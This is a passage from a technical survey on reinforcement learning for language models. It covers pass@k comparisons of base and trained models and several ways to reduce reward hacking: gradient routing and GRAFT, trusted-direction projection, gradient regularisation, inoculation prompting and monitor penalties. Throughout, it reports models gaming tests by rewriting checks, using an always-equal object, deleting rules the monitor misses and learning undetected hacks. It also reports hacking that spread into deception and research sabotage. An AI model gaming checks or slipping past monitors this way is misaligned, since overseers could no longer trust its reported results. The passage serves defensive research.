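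| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model does much better when each model gets one attempt, but the base model does better once each gets six, because training made one solution common and the trained model no longer produces another.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when allowed many. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models already contained all the reasoning paths the trained models used, and that training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

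A model can get a high pass@k through lucky guesses. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, 256 attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one correct answer. Wu and colleagues' Llama model got one AIME 2025 problem right through faulty reasoning. Counting only attempts with sound reasoning would remove such successes. If the base model's curve then fell well below the trained model's, training would have added more correct reasoning than the final answers suggest. If the base model still caught up as k grew, there would be a much stronger case that training changed how often the model produces solutions it could already reach.

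Pass@k also can't distinguish an ability the base model lacks from one it almost never uses. A solution that appears once in 100,000 attempts has only a 0.26% chance of appearing in 256 attempts. If training raises its frequency to 50%, users would reasonably call it a new ability, even though the equations describe a change in frequency.

The length of training matters too. Shao and colleagues suggest that training brings out latent abilities, but they limit this suggestion to the amounts of computation used in open-source work. In the simulation by Shang and colleagues, a policy spent a long time on a mediocre answer before finding the best one, and a pass@k test during that period would have missed the later change. Longer training could also narrow the policy further. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the whole pass@k curve repeatedly during a long run.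 If the trained model eventually stayed ahead of the base model at large *k*, and its extra solutions were sound, that would be evidence that training had expanded the range of problems it could solve.

Ordinary GRPO has difficulty expanding what a model can solve. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a success only about 0.16% of the time, and otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then trains it by reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Training can therefore expand what a model solves in 256 attempts, but here the teacher introduced the new reasoning and the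 reward helped consolidate it.

Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from training without a teacher. On their random arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. They think it learned to chain together single steps that it could already do accurately. If so, only the chaining was new, and even that is uncertain because 16 attempts are too few to show that the original model could never have done it.

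The same measurement can help show where a shortcut came from. If the always-equal object appears a few times in 1,000 answers from the untrained model, training made an existing trick common. Zhang's untrained models, for example, already produced the same wrong outputs as the trained ones. If the object never appears, the untrained model may still produce it too rarely for the sample to include it.

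### Controls for a claimed gain

A random-reward run shows how much a model improves when the reward contains no information about the task. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards added only 7.7 points beyond the gain from random ones. That difference is a rough measure of what correct rewards contribute, because the two rewards changed the model differently. With correct rewards, code reasoning became more common at first but then declined as the model got better at reasoning in words. The comparison also needs several runs of each kind, since random rewards can help in one run and do nothing in another.

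Testing a method on a second model family can show whether it depends on behavior specific to the first. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's majority answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but usually failed to improve models from other families. The conference page for *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and including spurious rewards as a control.

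New problems guard against memorisation if they differ from the old ones only in date. Comparing pass@k curves for the base and trained models shows whether training increased the number of problems the model can solve or only how reliably it solves them. Researchers should sample enough attempts to see whether the curves cross, and read some of the solutions that appear only after many attempts to check that they are not guesses.

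The base model also needs a fair starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the same base model given a few worked examples in its prompt. Adding a single sentence about Python to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points.

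For coding models, all of these comparisons need stronger tests than those used in training. Otherwise, a base model that submits the always-equal object once in 100 attempts would appear to solve almost every problem at pass@256.

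## Directing updates to chosen parts of the network

In ordinary training, every rewarded answer can change any weight that affects its probability. Developers can instead choose beforehand where some of those changes go. For example, they can confine the updates from suspicious answers to weights they later delete. Other methods restrict the directions in which the weights can move, or change the prompt used during training.

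### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a version of backpropagation in which developers choose which parts of the network each example may update. When a unit's error signal is added up from the units it feeds, gradient routing multiplies each contribution by an extra number, α:

error signal of *v* = Σ α × (error signal of *u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*, summed over the units *u* that *v* feeds

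A connection passes credit as usual when α is 1 and passes none when α is 0. The values can differ from one example to the next. They affect only the backward pass, so the whole network still helps produce the answer.

To remove an unwanted behaviour, developers add new units to some layers. During training, they let labelled examples of the behaviour update mainly the new units. They then delete those units (ablation) and briefly train the rest of the network on good data to repair the damage.

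If developers discard the labelled examples, which is simpler than routing, the unlabelled ones still reinforce the behaviour. Suppose a policy has two weights connected to the same shortcut cue, one to keep and one to delete. The cue has size 1, acting always earns the reward, and training stops when the logit reaches 3, which gives a 0.95 probability of acting. Developers have labelled half the examples. If they discard that half and train only the weight they keep, the remaining examples still bring that weight to 3. With routing, labelled examples update only the weight to be deleted, while unlabelled ones update both equally. The weight to be deleted therefore moves twice as far and ends at 2, while the other ends at 1. After the deletion, the policy acts on the cue with probability 0.73. With 90% of examples labelled, this falls to 0.57, close to the 0.50 of a policy that ignores the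 cue.

Cloud and colleagues propose a stronger effect, which they call *absorption*. The new units may develop features that are also useful on unlabelled examples, and training then pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn them. In one test, they trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the word "California" to a single number in its internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

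### Reinforcement learning with partial labels

Cloud and colleagues also tested routing in a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, but information about which square it had reached was available for training in only some episodes. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those squares.

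Their policy had two small networks, called experts, and a third network that set how much each expert contributed. When the agent reached a square under oversight, the update went only to the expert for that square, and the third network learned to select that expert. Episodes without oversight produced ordinary REINFORCE updates. After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert.

For comparison, they trained another agent with a reward of −1 for reaching the ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any square otherwise. It learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and go to nearby ghosts without it. Training only on episodes with oversight did not produce a competent agent when oversight was scarce. With 5% oversight, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight.

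The labels in this experiment were always correct when available, and each expert could guide the agent alone. Cloud and colleagues caution that deleting part of a policy will not generally leave its behaviour coherent. For example, they routed 20 virology-related words to one region of a 700-million-parameter language model. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text. Brief training on ordinary text, and then on two virology examples, reduced these increases to 0.182 on virology text and 0.032 on ordinary text.

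### Leakage and the cost of removal

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method to mask the gradients of the weights. The original version blocked credit at a unit's activity, which also altered the gradients of earlier layers and let some unwanted updates through. The new version also switches off the removable weights on data the researchers were confident was good, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.

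*Leakage* is the share of unlabelled unwanted data that the remaining network effectively learned from. In one experiment, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After ablation, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish data had no label, and it was higher in smaller models. For data filtering, leakage by this measure is always 100%, because an ordinary model learns fully from whatever the filter misses.

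Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence of absorption. Without any masking, Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the removable weights than in the weights they kept. But Spanish text updated the kept weights only slightly less strongly than English text did, so gradient size alone can't explain the low leakage.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same loss on general topics. The model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects took to learn it. A model that had unlearned biology by a standard method after training relearned it in 50 steps. The models were small, and the researchers measured loss on text, which may not track what a model can do in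 practice.

Later work applies routing to larger modular systems. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses it to train removable modules, aiming for a single training run that can replace training many models on filtered data. Its results were close to those of data filtering across model sizes. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies routing to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects a few of many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Hazardous text updates one set of experts and general text updates another, but both update the routers.

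### Routing reward hacks

In language models, a monitor can supply the labels. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this called GRAFT. It freezes the original model and adds two sets of units, called adapters, to every layer. Both adapters help generate answers during training. If the monitor flags an answer as a hack, the reward stays the same, but the update goes only to the adapter that developers will delete. Otherwise, the update goes to both adapters.

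Three details keep the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty or unbalancing training:

- GRAFT doubles the update that a flagged answer makes to the removable adapter, to make up for blocking the other one. Without this, training would push less strongly towards hacks that the monitor catches than towards those it misses.
- It leaves flagged answers out of the GRPO group's mean. Hacks tend to score highly, so including them would give the remaining answers negative advantages on average.
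- Adam's rescaling would cancel the doubling, so GRAFT bases it on the gradients before routing.

Developers can also switch off the removable adapter and train the model in a separate environment with no known loopholes, so that the part they keep learns to work without the adapter.

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT in Countdown-Code with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The monitor caught every check that the model had rewritten to pass trivially, but it caught no other hack. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped rewriting checks this way, but in about 26% of answers it deleted the rule that each number must be used once, which the monitor missed.

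With GRAFT, up to 38% of answers used the detectable hack before the researchers deleted one of the two adapters. Deleting it reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, below the 4.7% at the start of training. The remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model in a version of the task without loopholes. When the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of answers, so most of the benefit came from routing the updates.

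The penalty probably failed because it increased the undetected hack's advantage. That advantage is smaller when detected hacks already earn full reward, just as the honest sorting solution's advantage was smaller when the always-equal object passed. Under GRAFT, the model therefore had little incentive to find another hack, and undetected hacks never became common.

This can't explain all the results. In some smaller experiments, models produced undetected hacks throughout training and still lost them after ablation. In one, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a small bonus for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed". With penalties, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently, whereas GRAFT mostly removed both the detected words and "indeed". Ward and colleagues think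 that the removable adapter either makes undetected hacks so likely that they cause only small updates, or absorbs most of the updates they cause. They found only weak evidence for absorption, and gradient sizes did not separate as clearly as in Shilov and colleagues' work.

They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only 20% of the hacks were labeled. On 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked for hacks, the model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods produced few hacks and GRAFT had no clear advantage. This experiment used one training run per method. A model that refuses to hack when a user asks it to may be less useful for testing software.

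GRAFT can lose useful skills because honest answers update both adapters, and ablating one removes whatever it learned from those answers. In one sorting environment, the model hacked on every kind of prompt, so there were no honest answers left to reinforce and ablation could not recover the skill. A penalty did slightly better there because it changed which answers the model produced. Training without the separate environment made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but it left the model almost unable to do the task in two of the six small environments.

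### Keeping updates in trusted directions

Gradient routing needs someone to recognise at least some bad answers. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of good behaviour instead. It splits the total change in each weight matrix since training began into the same kind of input-output patterns that Muon equalises, ordered from strongest to weakest. These changes can have nearly full rank, but earlier work found that the strongest pattern accounts for much of the performance gain.

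Deng and colleagues compared the strongest output direction at steps 20 and 80. In a run without hacking, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. In a run with hacking, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the similarity was below 0.1 in some layers. But hacking in ordinary training was already common by about step 50, so the rotation between the two directions may only reflect a behaviour the model had learned by then. The comparison doesn't establish that rotation causes hacking or gives early warning of it.

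Their remedy, *trusted-direction projection*, begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. They take the strongest *K* output directions from the resulting changes and use them to filter every later gradient *G*:

*G*′ = *U*Λ*U*ᵀ*G*

The columns of *U* are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to the stronger ones. For example, if a gradient would change two outputs by 3 and 4 and only the first is trusted, the projection keeps the 3 and drops the 4.

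They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The table gives the true reward with the loophole removed.

| Method | Highest value | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, *K* = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, *K* = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
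| Projection, *K* = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Projection raised the highest true reward only slightly, and its main benefit was preventing the later collapse. Using more directions allowed more learning but gave less protection against the shortcut.

Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole. Projection onto the same number of random directions would be a useful control, because any tight restriction might make a shortcut slower to discover. The method restricts only the output side of each update. In the two-cue policy, both weights feed the same output, so projection would leave the shortcut's 80% share unchanged.

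*Gradient regularisation*, the second method in the table, needs no clean examples. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

*J* − γ‖∇*J*‖²

where *J* is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty on large gradients. To estimate the penalty's effect, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and compute the gradient again.

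The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. The argument is that if similar answers have similar true rewards, a sharp difference between their proxy rewards is probably an error. Avoiding sharp peaks should keep the policy where the proxy is more accurate. In one experiment, a small model learned to solve arithmetic word problems, with another language model scoring its answers. The gradient grew sharply as the small model began to exploit the scoring model, and regularisation prevented the collapse in true reward that otherwise followed.

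But the proof assumes continuous actions, whereas language models write discrete tokens. The proof also doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. The always-equal object may be in such a region, because it passes regardless of the names and comments around it. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, gradient regularisation only delayed the collapse.

### Changing the prompt

Developers can also change what a model learns from an update by changing the prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, they request the unwanted behaviour during training and remove the request afterwards. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues studied the method separately in 2025. Suppose a model is trained to imitate a hack whose first token has a probability of 0.05 under a neutral prompt, so the error signal for that token is 0.95. If requesting hacks in the prompt raises the probability to 0.80,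 the error signal falls to 0.20. Training then has less to change, and the model can learn to hack only when asked.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) describes *recontextualisation*, which generates answers with one prompt and trains on them with a more permissive one. For example, researchers might ask a model to be honest, then train it on its answers as if the prompt had told it to lie. This teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits bad behaviour. The reverse, generating answers with the more permissive prompt and training on them with the stricter one, had made GPT-4o-mini hack more, even though it was trained only on honest answers.

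In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini produced 50 answers to each request and was trained on the one that scored best on an easily gamed measure. Using the same prompt for sampling and training increased gaming, whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or didn't mention it. Recontextualisation, which changes the prompt between sampling and training, reduced gaming. A general instruction to overfit to the evaluation worked better than one that named the exact trick, so developers may need only a rough guess at the measure's flaw.

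Recontextualisation can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. In another experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned from a reward model that scored lies above honest answers when a lie detector missed them. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualisation achieved a higher true reward than ordinary training. When it caught 95%, ordinary training achieved the higher true reward and reduced lying from 11.2% of answers to 4.4%, compared with 6.0% for recontextualisation. Recontextualised models also followed instructions somewhat less well in some tests, perhaps because they had trained on many answers that ignored the prompt.

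The training prompt can also affect what a model learns alongside a hack. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in coding environments from the company's own training (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). A model that learned to hack these environments also behaved deceptively and tried to sabotage research. When the training prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack but mostly did not develop this broader misbehaviour.

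A plausible explanation is that, under an ordinary prompt, features for ignoring what developers want also help the model hack, so the reward strengthens them. When the prompt allows hacking, those features contribute less. The result is strong evidence that rewarding the same action can teach a model different things in different contexts. It does not show that inoculation removes the hack, or how much inoculation affects a model's ability to do its tasks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide broader misalignment that appears only when the context contains certain triggers, so developers should also test models with prompts that resemble the training prompt.

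### How well simpler interventions work

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose settings in which penalties fail, but penalties can work well elsewhere. In one benchmark, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems where its code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without intervention, the model eventually hacked in about 79% of its answers. When a monitor recognised every hack, penalising flagged answers kept hacking near zero, and discarding them kept it at 0.9%. The models trained with either method solved at least as many problems as one trained without the loophole.

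With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, one of three runs with penalties still learned to hack. A successful hack earned 3.5 if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure usually received a reward of 0.5, so hacking was still rewarded more on average. Increasing the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest answers more when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

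A monitor's accuracy did not reliably predict whether hacking would occur. A probe of the model's internal activity was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. A language model judge was right only about half the time, but penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection. Discarding the answers the judge flagged failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs. In one of these, the answers grew much longer, which made the judge less accurate. Inoculation prompting gave partial protection that varied widely between runs.

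The benchmark suggests that developers should try penalties when their monitor catches most hacks and its mistakes are hard to exploit. Gradient routing has a clearer advantage when the monitor consistently misses a kind of hack that the model can learn. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half the prompts allowed hacks, inoculation prompting, which used no monitor during training, did as well as GRAFT.

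### What developers must know in advance

Each method relies on different knowledge about the flaw. The table applies this to the sorting task.

| Method | What developers must supply | What this means for the always-equal object |
|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | Labels for most hacks the model could adopt | A monitor that catches nearly every way to fool the tests |
| Gradient routing | Labels for some hacks, with enough in common with the rest | A monitor that catches some of these programs |
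| Trusted-direction projection | Clean examples of the task | Programs that developers know sort correctly |
| Gradient regularisation | No examples, only a penalty strength | Nothing specific, but the trick must depend on a sharp peak in the reward |
| Inoculation prompting or recontextualisation | A guess at the flaw | A suspicion that programs may exploit the tests |

This knowledge can be wrong in ways that the training score does not reveal. If the monitor recognises only classes that override equality, routing may leave hard-coded answers in place because they share too few features with those classes. Directions taken from clean sorting programs may be too narrow for other coding tasks. A prompt about exploiting tests may have little effect on a model that internally represents its trick as a correct solution, as the model in the study by Beigi and colleagues seemed to at step 40.

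Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could combine some of these methods, using some monitors to set the reward and others to route gradients. It would make sense to use the monitors that are hardest to fool for the reward, because the model will learn to exploit any weakness there. Developers would also need to keep at least one check out of training altogether to measure the hacks that remain after ablation.
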